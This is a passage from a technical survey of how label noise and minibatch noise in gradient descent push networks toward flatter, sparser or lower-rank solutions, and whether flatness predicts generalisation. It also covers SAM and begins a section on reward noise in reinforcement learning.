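With η = 0.01, label noise takes about a hundred times as long to have its effect as dropout of the same variance. Dropout, like noise on the inputs, changes the average loss, and gradient descent responds to that change directly. Zero-mean label noise is slower because it works only through its fluctuations.

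Minibatch noise can still regularise. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) showed that minibatch SGD on squared loss is mathematically the same as full-batch gradient descent with label noise whose variance is proportional to the current training loss. The noise is therefore strong while the loss is high and fades as the fit improves.

A high learning rate can make the weights bounce from one side of a valley in the loss to the other, so that the loss stays roughly level until the learning rate drops. In experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the test error ranged from 12 to 35 per cent depending on the learning rate and its schedule. Training for longer at a high learning rate led to better test results, even though the training loss did not fall during that time. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that SGD acts like gradient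 descent with constant label noise while the loss is level. If so, this would help explain why small batches did as well as label noise in the CIFAR-100 test by HaoChen and colleagues.

Even minibatch noise that doesn't vanish may not consistently push the weights towards one kind of solution. Damian and colleagues built a model with six parameters and 13 training examples, some of which contradict each other, so the errors never disappear. In simulations, two of the parameters moved round a circle for as long as training ran. At each point on the circle, the noise was strongest in a different direction and pushed the weights on to the next point. This cannot happen with label noise of equal strength on every example, because its strength in each direction is proportional to the curvature, so it always pushes the weights downhill on the same function R.

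### What the theorems assume

All of these theorems require fresh noise. The two general ones, by Damian and colleagues and by Li, Wang and Arora, also assume a smooth model. The main experiment uses ResNet-18, whose ReLU neurons change slope abruptly at zero, so neither theorem strictly applies to that network.

Both describe training that starts close to an exact fit, or at least close enough for gradient descent to reach one. Damian and colleagues prove separately that very wide networks get that close from a random start. The theory does not cover early training in ordinary networks, when the loss is still high.

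The guarantees also differ in what they promise:

| | Damian and colleagues | Li, Wang and Arora |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Below the limit of stability | Approaches zero |
| Strength λ | Small, through a low learning rate or a large batch | Approaches zero with the learning rate |
| Zero-loss set | No special shape, but the loss must not be too flat around it | A smooth surface with the same number of steep directions everywhere |
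| Result | Training passes near a stationary point of L + λR at some step | Training follows a known path for a fixed time |

As in the 2019 theorem, a stationary point need not be the flattest exact fit. The proofs that training reaches the best solution and that this solution predicts well on new data apply only to the sparse linear models. They do not establish whether a low trace has the same benefit in deep networks.

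The theory also compares only solutions that fit the same data exactly. Xu and colleagues point out that the final sharpness in their model depends on the labels but not on the starting point, so larger labels can make training end at a sharper point than where it started. In the product model, the flattest fit has a trace of 2 when the label is 1 and 20 when the label is 10.

Most large networks are now trained with Adam or similar methods, which adjust the learning rate for each weight. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* proves that, under label noise, Adam lowers the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, whereas SGD lowers the sum of the entries themselves. If one solution has diagonal entries 9 and 0 and another has 4 and 4, SGD favours the second (a sum of 8 against 9), while Adam favours the first (square roots that add up to 3 against 4). This stronger bias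 toward zeros let Adam recover sparse linear models from less data than SGD, but it gave no advantage in a problem where the simple solution was a low-rank matrix.

Label noise helps much less in ordinary training than it does in moving a network out of a poor fit. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from a normal random start for 160 passes over the data, without momentum or weight decay. Flipping 5 to 20 per cent of the labels at each step raised test accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. Some of that gain may again come from the smoothed average loss.

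## 2021–2026: from flat solutions to sparse and low-rank ones

Different weights can compute the same function but have different Hessian traces, as in the product model. To learn how flatness affects predictions, researchers have therefore studied which function the flattest exact fit computes in various types of model. In several linear models, this function uses few features or has low rank. For nonlinear networks, the proofs need stronger assumptions. Recent work also analyses training from the start and finds a benefit of label noise that does not depend on flatness.

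### Label noise as a Lasso penalty

HaoChen and colleagues studied a linear model in which the coefficient of feature j is the square of a weight, βⱼ = θⱼ². The Lasso, a standard method for finding sparse coefficients, minimises the squared error plus a multiple of the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation* (Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion, 2022) showed that label noise has the same effect in this model without any penalty in the loss.

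The penalty arises because label noise multiplies each weight by a random factor 1 + u, where u averages zero. The logarithm of βⱼ then changes by

2 log(1 + u) ≈ 2u − u²

The term 2u averages out, but −u² is never positive. If each step uses all n examples, its average is −4η²σ²hⱼ/n, where hⱼ is the mean square of feature j in the training data. So the noise lowers log βⱼ at a constant rate, however large or small βⱼ is. Gradient descent on the clean labels also changes log βⱼ, by −4η times the slope of the loss L with respect to βⱼ. Together, the two changes average

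−4η (slope of L + λhⱼ), with λ = ησ²/n

A term λhⱼβⱼ in the loss would add exactly the constant slope λhⱼ. Training therefore behaves as if it were minimising

L + λ (h₁β₁ + h₂β₂ + … + h_dβ_d)

No coefficient can be negative, so this is a Lasso with a separate weight hⱼ for each feature. The sum in brackets is a quarter of the Hessian's trace, which agrees with the general formula of Damian and colleagues. Unlike a penalty on βⱼ², this one has a gradient that does not shrink as βⱼ approaches zero, so it can remove a feature completely.

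Too much noise removes useful features as well. For a single feature with a mean square of 1 and a true coefficient b, the penalised loss is lowest at b − λ, or at zero if λ exceeds b. With two uncorrelated features, the results are:

| λ | Coefficient with true value 1 | Coefficient with true value 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues proved that, in overparametrised models and under certain conditions on the data, weak noise drives the irrelevant coefficients to zero exponentially fast. The relevant ones keep fluctuating around the Lasso solution, within a range of order √λ. Under the same conditions, strong noise drives every coefficient to zero. The theorems don't cover the noise levels in between.

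The noise can be very weak, unlike the enormous label errors in the 2020 theorem of HaoChen and colleagues. In an experiment with 40 examples and 100 features, 4 of them relevant, λ was about one millionth. Gradient descent and SGD both failed to find the sparse solution on clean labels, but found it to within about 0.0016 with label noise. Gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step, so random sampling of examples was not necessary.

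The weights hⱼ make the result depend on the scale of the features. Suppose the only training example has input (1, 2) and label 1, so the coefficients (1, 0) and (0, ½) both fit it. An ordinary Lasso selects (0, ½), which has the smaller sum. Label noise leads to (1, 0), because the weighted penalty β₁ + 4β₂ is 1 for (1, 0) and 2 for (0, ½). If a change of units turned the second feature's value from 2 into 0.2, the label-noise solution would use the second feature instead. Scaling all features to the same mean square removes this dependence on units.

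The theorems cover squared loss, nonnegative coefficients and fresh noise on labels that the model could fit exactly without it. They also approximate the separate training steps by a continuous random process, which is accurate for small learning rates.

### Deep linear networks and low rank

Deep matrix factorisation learns a matrix M as a product of several weight matrices, one per layer, from weighted sums of M's entries. Blanc and colleagues used a two-layer version in their 2019 matrix experiment, but linked flatness to a small nuclear norm only on average over random measurements. In *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023), Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues proved the link for particular sets of measurements and any depth of at least two.

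The calculation is easiest to follow with numbers in place of matrices. Let the network be a product of L positive weights, w₁w₂…w_L = m. The derivative of the product with respect to wⱼ is m/wⱼ, so on a single example with input 1 the trace is

R = m²/w₁² + m²/w₂² + … + m²/w_L²

For a given m, this is smallest when all the weights are equal, where it is L·m^(2(L−1)/L). With two layers it is 2m, as in the product model. Once the layers are balanced, only a smaller product can make the solution flatter.

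For matrices, the nuclear norm takes the place of m. It is the sum of the singular values, which measure the strength of the separate patterns that make up a matrix. A matrix with singular values 5 and 0 (rank 1) has the same sum of squared entries as one with singular values 3 and 4 (rank 2), but its nuclear norm is 5 instead of 7.

The proof requires that, for every rank-one matrix, the average squared measurement is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The nuclear norm of the flattest exact fit is then at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the smallest nuclear norm of any exact fit, or three times for ε = ½. Random Gaussian measurements very probably meet this condition if their number is a large enough multiple of the matrix's rows plus columns.

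Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues tested this by training networks with 2, 3, 5 and 10 layers, using fresh Gaussian label noise, to recover a 60 by 60 matrix of rank 3 from 600 measurements. The matrix has 3,600 entries but only 351 degrees of freedom. The exact fit with the smallest sum of squared entries would have an expected error 83 per cent as large as predicting zero everywhere. With label noise, the trace and the nuclear norm fell together, the nuclear norm reached its lowest possible value, and the test loss dropped sharply. SGD without label noise ended with a much higher test loss. Its training loss occasionally spiked, even after falling to 10⁻¹², and the test loss improved after each spike. Gatmiry and colleagues could not fully explain this effect.

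The theorem describes the flattest exact fit but does not show that training reaches it. Flatness also does not lead to a low rank on every dataset. For example, suppose the only measurement is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which equals 1. For a symmetric matrix with nonnegative eigenvalues sᵢ, the lowest possible trace of the Hessian is then proportional to the sum of sᵢ^(2(L−1)/L). The table compares two matrices that fit this measurement.

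| Layers | Eigenvalues 1 and 0 (rank 1) | Eigenvalues ½ and ½ (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.57 |

With more than two layers, the flatter solution has the higher rank. Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues suggest that SGD's success in deep networks may be closely tied to properties of the data.

### Nonlinear networks whose neurons merge

Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, studied a nonlinear network with m neurons:

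f(x) = φ(θ₁·x) + φ(θ₂·x) + … + φ(θ_m·x)

Training changes the weight vectors θⱼ, while every neuron's output counts equally. If all inputs have length 1, each neuron adds the square of φ's slope to the trace. Take φ(z) = z³ + z, two neurons and one example with label 4. The neurons can share the work or leave it to one of them:

| Values that the neurons receive | Outputs | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 + 2 | 4² + 4² = 32 |
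| 1.38 and 0 | 4 + 0 | 6.7² + 1² ≈ 46 |

Sharing equally gives a flatter fit. In general, at the flattest exact fit, all m neurons receive the same value for any given training example, so they act as a single neuron.

This result requires φ to have a positive slope and a positive third derivative everywhere. The function z³ + z meets both conditions, as do similar odd powers with a linear term, but ReLU and tanh do not. The training inputs must also be linearly independent, so there can be no more examples than input dimensions.

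Under these conditions and one more technical condition on φ, label noise SGD with a small enough learning rate reaches the flattest exact fit from any starting point. The general theorems of 2021 guaranteed only a stationary point, which might not be a flattest fit, but here every stationary point is one. At a stationary point, the second derivative of φ must have the same value at every neuron for a given example. Because the third derivative is positive, the second derivative never repeats a value, so all neurons must receive the same input value for that example. Training takes on the order of 1/(η²σ²) steps, apart from a factor that grows slowly with the required accuracy.

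The theorem does not show that the merged network predicts well on new inputs, and with so few examples a linear model could also fit the training data. In small experiments outside the theorem's conditions, the neurons still became more alike. With six examples in five dimensions, the matrix of values that the neurons receive fell to rank two, the lowest rank that could fit the data. With 15 examples in ten dimensions, 30 neurons gathered into a few clusters.

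### Fewer active neurons

Cornacchia and colleagues compared ReLU networks trained with and without label perturbation. They measured simplicity by how many neurons are active (give a nonzero output) for a typical input.

| Task and network | Perturbation | Active without it | Active with it | Effect on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube surfaces, 240 hidden neurons | 20% of labels redrawn at each step | 40% | 20% | Error fell from 49% to 21% |
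| MNIST, 600 hidden neurons | 10% of labels redrawn at each step | 25% | 6% | Error fell |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 (last hidden layer) | Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 46.9% | 27.5% | Accuracy just over 92% either way |

In the cube task, the network must distinguish points on the surface of a 60-dimensional cube from points on the surface of a slightly smaller one. Cornacchia and colleagues chose this task because a network with few active neurons can represent the answer, so the large gain there is weak evidence about ordinary tasks. On CIFAR-10, activity became much sparser but accuracy did not improve.

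The CIFAR-10 result also shows that a change in the average loss can make activity sparser without any randomness. This may explain why label noise had a similar effect on MNIST when training adjusted only one layer, even though the theory of Blanc and colleagues predicts no drift in that case.

Cornacchia and colleagues proved that when a ReLU network misclassifies an example, a small enough training step on it shrinks the weights in every layer. Training on a flipped label has the same effect if the network had classified the example correctly, because its prediction now counts as a mistake. Correct labels enlarge the weights again, and where the average loss is lowest, the two effects cancel to a first approximation. The theorem can explain why label flips stop the weights from growing, but not why many neurons become inactive. When every label is random, a different mechanism appears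 in networks with bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input). The biases drift downwards until hardly any input activates a hidden neuron.

### Leaving the lazy regime

Label noise shrinks the input weights of a wide two-layer linear network, which eventually takes the network out of the lazy regime. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues treat this escape as the first of two phases of training. The shrinkage depends on fluctuations in the output weights. While a neuron's output weight a is small, each change in a reduces ‖w‖², the squared length of the neuron's input weights, by roughly the square of that change. If a rises by 0.01 and then falls by 0.01, it returns to its starting value, but ‖w‖² has fallen by about 0.0002. Label noise keeps changing the output weight, so these reductions accumulate.

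In the second phase, all the weights are small. The input weights first turn towards the true solution, and the weights then grow to fit the data. Earlier research had found that training from small initial weights encourages feature learning. Label noise creates a similar situation when the initial weights are larger.

The proofs analyse three different processes rather than one training run. The theorem about label noise covers only the escape from the lazy regime. For the further shrinkage, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues analysed a substitute process in which each output weight jumps at random between three values, and for the second phase they analysed gradient descent without noise. In that phase they also assumed a fixed number of input dimensions and at least 1/η² examples, which is enough data that only one linear function fits it. Label noise can then change how the network represents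 the function but not which function it learns, so the theory does not explain better predictions.

The experiments give some evidence that the same process occurs in nonlinear networks. On 64 images from CIFAR-10, a wide residual network without label noise behaved much like its linear approximation. With label noise, its loss curve was different and its first-layer weights shrank.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also ran a pruning test on the ResNet-18 networks that had gained about 1.5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 from label flips. After training, they removed the same share of weights from networks trained with and without flips. Those trained with flips were more accurate, which suggests that they depended on fewer weights. These runs left out weight decay, which also shrinks weights, so label noise might add less in standard training.

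### Suppressing memorised input noise

Huang and colleagues found a benefit of label noise in training where the loss never gets close to zero, so the benefit involves no drift along the zero-loss set. Each example in their data has two patches. The fixed pattern is a vector μ multiplied by the label, which is +1 or −1. The random patch contains d independent values with variance s², adjusted to make the patch perpendicular to μ. They trained only the first layer of a two-layer convolutional network with squared ReLU neurons, using logistic loss and the whole dataset at every step.

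Early in training, learning is a race between the pattern and the random patches. All n examples contain the pattern, and the network's response to it grows at a rate proportional to ‖μ‖². Each random patch has a squared length of about s²d but appears in only one example, so the response to it grows at a rate proportional to s²d/n. The pattern's speed relative to that of a random patch is therefore

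n‖μ‖²/(s²d)

The theorems assume that this ratio is small, which means that memorisation wins at first.

With a flip rate of 0.1, the memorised response to a patch grows a little in nine out of ten steps and shrinks by more in the tenth. As the network becomes more confident, the increases get smaller and the decreases get larger, so the memorised response levels off. A single flip has little effect on the response to the shared pattern, because the update to that response averages over all the examples. Huang and colleagues proved that this response continues to grow exponentially until it determines the predictions. The error on new inputs is then at most 2exp(−Cd/n²), for some constant C, compared with at least 24 per cent under plain gradient descent.

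The guarantee requires a dimension d of at least order n², small initial weights, a low learning rate and a flip rate that is neither too high nor too low. Training with flips also takes more steps to reach a low test error than plain gradient descent takes to fit the training data.

The simulations suggest that the benefit extends beyond these conditions. One used 200 examples and a flip rate of 0.1, with only 2,000 dimensions, far below n² (40,000). Its ratio of speeds was 1.6, which is not small either. Plain gradient descent still fitted the training data and predicted poorly. With label flips, the training loss stayed around 0.5 while test accuracy rose steadily.

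### From small models to language models

The proofs in this section apply to quite different models and kinds of noise:

| Work | Model | Loss | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues | Linear, with squared weights | Squared | Fresh, Gaussian |
| Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues | Linear, two or more layers | Squared | None in the proof; fresh, Gaussian in the experiments |
| Gatmiry, Li and colleagues | Two layers, smooth neurons, first layer trained | Squared | Fresh, Gaussian |
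| Cornacchia and colleagues | ReLU and similar networks | Logistic and hinge | One wrong label, or entirely random labels |
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | Linear, two layers, both trained | Squared | Fresh, +σ or −σ, in the first phase only |
| Huang and colleagues | Two layers, squared ReLU, first layer trained | Logistic | Fresh flips |

None of these proofs covers a transformer, and the experiments above use small networks and image classifiers. Evidence about language models is more limited and less direct. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, studied ordinary minibatch noise in language models, without adding label noise.

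The randomness of text resembles fresh label noise. Suppose "mat" follows a certain phrase in 70 per cent of texts and "sofa" in the other 30 per cent. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has the lowest possible loss. Each text still moves its weights, because the gradient on the logit for "mat" is −0.3 when the next word is "mat" and +0.7 when it is "sofa". The model cannot memorise this variation as long as every text is new. Liu, Xie and colleagues proved that minibatch SGD therefore drifts towards flatter solutions among those with the lowest loss.

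The experiments used artificial text generated from known probabilities, so that the lowest possible loss could be calculated. The models had between 2 million and 730 million parameters, and most were transformers. After the loss had levelled off, further training still improved accuracy on other tasks that reused what the model had learned. Larger models also did better on these tasks than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Among models with the same loss, a lower Hessian trace was correlated with higher accuracy.

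These experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam, while the theorem covers SGD. That difference matters because Adam lowers a different measure of sharpness under label noise than SGD does, as *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* proved. Liu, Xie and colleagues' proof that the flattest model learns the most useful features covers only a simplified artificial language of nested brackets. They did not test real text at the lowest possible loss because training a model that far would have taken too much computation.

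## 2017–2026: does a flatter solution generalise better?

Even where label noise provably leads to a flatter solution, the model improves only if flatter solutions predict better on new data. The usual argument that they do is that a flat solution does not depend on very precise weights. Huang and Deng connect this idea to theorems that bound the error of a network whose weights vary at random. A flat solution allows more variation at the same loss, which strengthens the guarantee. However, such guarantees typically also depend on other quantities, such as the size or number of the weights, as Wen, Li and Ma (2023) point out in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*.

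### The same function can be flat or sharp

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that a sharp network can make exactly the same predictions as a flat one. Take a network with a single ReLU neuron and two positive weights:

f(x) = v · max(0, ux)

Multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves f(x) unchanged for every x. The trace of the Hessian does change. For one training example with input 1 and label 1, it is u² + v², as in the product model:

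| u | v | Prediction for x = 3 | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | ⅓ | 3 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3 | 10,000 |

All four networks have the same test error on any dataset. Dinh and colleagues proved that almost any solution of a ReLU network has equivalents that are arbitrarily sharp, and that rescaling a deep network can sharpen many directions at once. Changing a parameter's units also changes the sharpness. The loss ½w² has curvature 1 with respect to w, but if w = 10z, its curvature with respect to z is 100.

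The objection disproves the claim that sharp solutions must predict badly. It is weaker against claims about the flattest solutions, because no rescaling in this example brings the trace below 2. However, Dinh and colleagues found that rescaling can also make any solution look arbitrarily flat when a network uses weight normalisation, which stores the size and direction of a group of weights separately.

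The rescaling objection can be answered well for label noise, because the noise itself selects one scaling. In the product model, fresh noise shrinks u² − v² until the two weights are equal in size, and the ReLU network above follows the same rule while its neuron is active. Once the weights are balanced, the trace depends only on the function, so comparing the traces of two solutions compares their functions.

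The values that noise favours still depend on how the model is written. *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the product uv with ½v(3u² − v² + 3). Its theory predicts that noisy training of this model favours the values −1 and +1 instead of values near zero. Such a preference is useful only if it suits the data. On a physics problem where the correct values were −1 and +1, the model did about as well as one with a tuned explicit penalty.

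The reply also assumes that label noise finds the flattest scaling, which Xu and colleagues showed to be true only if the noise is equally strong in every output. With two outputs, SGD lowers

σ₁² ‖∇f₁‖² + σ₂² ‖∇f₂‖²

averaged over the inputs, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the noise levels. The trace counts both outputs equally. If the first output is much noisier, training makes it less sensitive to the weights and accepts a more sensitive second output in return. Their formula gives the following traces for a two-layer linear network that learns to copy two uncorrelated inputs with unit variance:

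| Ratio of noise levels | Trace that SGD reaches | Lowest possible trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 to 10 | 18.7 | 8 |
| 1 to 100 | 146 | 8 |

In experiments with several architectures, including a transformer, more uneven noise also led to sharper solutions. When Xu and colleagues switched a linear network to full-batch gradient descent, the sharpening stopped, which confirms that the noise caused it. They suggest that language has this kind of uneven noise, because words such as "the" are often easy to predict while nouns and verbs are not. If so, this noise may push language models towards sharper solutions.

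### Measurements on modern networks

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested flatness using adaptive sharpness, a measure that rescaling does not change. It perturbs each weight in proportion to its size and measures how much the loss rises. In the ReLU example, changing u by 1 per cent changes the output by 1 per cent, whether u is 1 or 100.

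They compared models with the same architecture and training set, using a rank correlation that is 1 if sharper models always have a higher test error and −1 if they always have a lower one.

| Models | Relationship between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Correlation near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained on captions, nearly all of them further trained on ImageNet | No useful prediction on ImageNet; sharper models did better on sketches and other unusual images |
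| 50 versions of the language model BERT that differ only in their random seed | Correlation of 0.04 at most |
| ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on how they scaled the outputs |

The BERT result is striking because the models' errors on one of the tests ranged from 45 to 95 per cent. Andriushchenko and colleagues' explanation for the CLIP result is that high learning rates in the further training led to flatter solutions but also changed features that CLIP had learned from a much larger dataset.

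The large ImageNet models had not necessarily fitted their training data, so theories about networks that fit their data exactly may not apply to them. The CIFAR-10 test therefore included only networks with a training error of at most 1 per cent, and flatness still did not predict which were best. Among ResNets trained with the same kinds of data augmentation (artificial changes to the training images), the flatter ones did have lower test errors. They also tended to have higher learning rates, which could explain both their flatness and their lower errors, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Damian and colleagues.

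These comparisons rule out flatness as a general sign of quality, but they do not test label noise directly. They compare finished models from different training runs, so lowering the trace within one run could still improve generalisation even if flatness and generalisation correlate poorly across runs.

Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that no measure of sharpness can work for all data. In a linear model whose coefficients are products of two weights, one version of adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and another equals the largest absolute value. The coefficients (1, 0) are therefore flatter than (0.6, 0.6) by the first measure but sharper by the second. The first measure is the better guide if only a few features matter, and the second if all of them do.

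Later work supports this caution. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) averaged the weights of the original CLIP with those of versions trained further. A model's overall sharpness again failed to predict its accuracy on unusual images, although sharpness measured layer by layer did better. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that both sharp and flat models can generalise perfectly on artificial tasks.

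### Flattest solutions that only memorise

Wen, Li and Ma asked whether the flattest exact fit always predicts well. In their task, each example has 30 inputs, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is designed to find flat solutions. At each step, it moves the weights a small distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. For the loss ½cw² with w above zero, the ordinary gradient is cw and SAM's is c(w + ρ). The extra term, cρ, is larger where the curvature c is higher. A variant called 1-SAM does this for each example separately. With small steps, it favours solutions that fit the training data exactly and have a low Hessian trace, as label noise SGD does.

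Wen and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks of different designs on 100 examples. Two of the designs included simplified versions of batch and layer normalisation, which control the size of the hidden neurons' outputs.

| Network | Do all the flattest fits predict well? | Does 1-SAM find a fit that predicts well? |
|---|---|---|
| Without bias terms | Yes, with enough data | Yes |
| With bias terms | No | No |
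| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes, with suitable data | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

The first two networks differ because bias terms let a neuron respond to a single training example and no other input. A network with 100 such neurons fits all 100 examples but outputs zero for the rest of the roughly one billion possible inputs. Without a bias, a neuron that ignores an input x responds to −x, so it is active on about half of all inputs and cannot single out one example.

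The memorising network is also as flat as an exact fit can be. If one neuron is active, with output h and output weight a, then ah must equal the label, +1 or −1, and the squared derivatives add up to h² + 31a², where 31 counts the 30 inputs and the bias. This sum is at least 2√31, or about 11.1, and splitting the output among several neurons doesn't lower that minimum. A network with four neurons that computes the correct rule has exactly the same trace, so flatness doesn't favour the rule over the memorised answers.

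In the network with bias terms, 1-SAM reached a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but its predictions on new data were much worse, and they deteriorated further after 4,000 passes through the data. With layer normalisation, 1-SAM predicted almost perfectly, although equally flat solutions that memorise the training data exist there too. Something other than the final flatness must have led 1-SAM to the solution that generalises, and Wen and colleagues could not identify what it was. They also did not test label noise SGD, which might reach a different solution among equally flat ones.

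### Why SAM helps with fixed label noise

SAM also improves training on wrong labels, but Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why Is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, found a cause other than flatness. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a fixed 30 per cent of the labels wrong. As usual with fixed label noise, test accuracy peaked in the middle of training, long before the loss had settled. The benefit therefore depends on early stopping and cannot come from the flatness of the final solution. SAM's advantage also persisted in networks that were not overparametrised.

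To locate the cause, Baek and colleagues split each example's gradient into two factors, the error in the predicted probabilities and the network's Jacobian (the derivatives of its outputs with respect to the weights). They then applied SAM's perturbation to only one factor at a time.

| Training method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 52.5% |
| SAM's disturbance in the error only | 54.1% |
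| SAM's disturbance in the Jacobian only | 69.2% |
| Full 1-SAM | 69.5% |
| SGD with penalties that imitate the Jacobian effect | 60.8% |

In a linear classifier the Jacobian is the input, so SAM can change an example's gradient only through the error. It helps by giving relatively more weight to examples the model already fits. Suppose a correctly labelled example has a logit of 4 in favour of its label, and a mislabelled one has a logit of 1 against its label. Their errors, which scale their gradients, are 0.018 and 0.73. If SAM's perturbation shifts both logits by 1 away from their labels, the errors become 0.047 and 0.88. The correctly labelled example's error grows by a factor of 2.6 and the mislabelled one's by 1.2, which slows memorisation of the wrong label. Deep networks show the same reweighting, but judging by the table, it contributes little to their accuracy.

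The Jacobian effect is harder to describe in deep networks. Baek and colleagues calculated that in a two-layer linear network it acts approximately like a penalty on the hidden neurons' outputs and the last layer's weights. Smaller outputs keep the network less certain, so correctly labelled examples continue to influence training after the network classifies them correctly. Adding such penalties to SGD recovered about half of SAM's advantage, and the other half remains unexplained.

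This resembles the benefit that Huang and colleagues proved for fresh label flips. In both cases, training limits how much the network can memorise individual examples, and neither explanation requires the network to reach a flat solution that fits the training data exactly.

### When fresh noise stops helping

Too much fresh noise prevents a good fit. For instance, in the linear model that behaves like a Lasso, it removes useful features along with irrelevant ones.

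Strong noise can also destabilise training. Suppose the product model has reached its flattest fit, u = v = 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. A single noisy step then has these effects:

| Noise level σ | Output after noise of +σ | Output after noise of −σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 |

In the last case, noise of −10 sets both weights to exactly zero. The gradient is then also zero, so the model never recovers. The condition that Aladrah and colleagues derive for balancing at a fixed output still holds at this noise level, since it allows σ up to about 14. The fit can therefore fail at noise levels that still favour balanced weights.

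Weak noise has the opposite problem, because the drift may not finish within the training budget. It takes on the order of B/(η²σ²) steps, and one pass through n examples takes n/B steps, so the number of passes needed is roughly

B²/(η²σ²n)

For 50,000 examples and σ = 0.5, this is about 8 passes with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 32. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 256, it is about 52,000 passes, far more than anyone would run. Stronger noise or a higher learning rate would shorten the drift but worsen the fit.

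These results may not apply to training that uses each example only once. Even a stored error then acts much like fresh noise, because the model never sees it again. But the drift theory describes movement among solutions that already have the lowest possible loss, and a single pass may end long before the model reaches them. The benefit that Huang and colleagues proved does not require an exact fit, but it comes from suppressing memorisation over repeated passes, and there is probably less to suppress in a single pass.

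Their theorem also limits the flip rate from both sides. Below the lower limit, the number of flipped labels varies too much for the proof to work, and above the upper limit the flips overwhelm the true signal. The theorem gives no numerical value for the upper limit. For two classes, flipping labels with probability p reduces the average label from 1 to 1 − 2p:

| Flip rate | Average label |
|---|---|
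| 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

At a flip rate of 0.5, the labels carry no information. In simulations, Huang and colleagues found that flipping labels still had an advantage over ordinary gradient descent at rates of 0.3 and 0.4. Their artificial data made memorisation unusually easy, as did their VGG-16 test, which used only 1,000 training images, 5,000 passes through the data and a flip rate of 0.2. The results show that heavy noise can help when memorisation is the main problem, but they do not identify the flip rate at which accuracy begins to fall.

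A clearer downturn appears in *Towards Scalable Meta-Learning of near-optimal Interpretable Models via Synthetic Model Generations* (2025), which compared five levels of label noise:

| Label noise | Highest accuracy | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10–30% | About 0.68 | Within 25,000 steps |
| 40% | About 0.66 | Around 40,000 steps |
| 50% | About 0.56 | No clear improvement in 100,000 steps |

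The paper concludes that moderate noise improves learning, but its sweep had no run without noise, so it cannot show that 10 per cent noise is better than none. A decline like this one could come from fixed noise or from fresh noise, as in the DisturbLabel experiments. The noise level at which accuracy starts to fall probably varies with the task, because it depends on how much memorisation there is to prevent and how much of the true signal the noise removes.

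## 2018–2025: random noise in the rewards of reinforcement learning

Label noise makes the weights drift towards flatter fits. How much of this effect carries over to reinforcement learning depends on the method. Value learning trains a network to predict future reward, so noise in the reward is also noise in the label. Policy-gradient methods use the reward to set how much more likely an action should become. They have no target value to fit, and noise affects them differently.

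### Value learning: the reward as part of a label

A value network Q(s, a) predicts the total future reward after an agent takes action a in state s. Later rewards count for slightly less, by a factor γ per step. Most methods don't wait to observe the total. They take the next reward r and the next state s′, and train Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the next action. This is temporal-difference (TD) learning, and the use of the network's own prediction in the target is called bootstrapping.

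Fresh noise ε in the reward adds ηε∇Q(s, a) to the update, just as label noise would. But bootstrapping changes the theory, because the target moves whenever the weights do. Many methods also reuse stored rewards, which turns fresh noise into fixed noise.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, extended the proofs of Blanc and of Damian and their colleagues to bootstrapped targets. They added no noise to the rewards. Their theorem covers TD updates with random Gaussian disturbances, whose form is a modelling assumption. Let g be the gradient of Q(s, a) with respect to the weights, and g′ the gradient of Q(s′, a′). In the simplest version of the theorem, training is stable only at stationary points, along the set of exact fits, of

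R = Σ (‖g‖² − γ g·g′)

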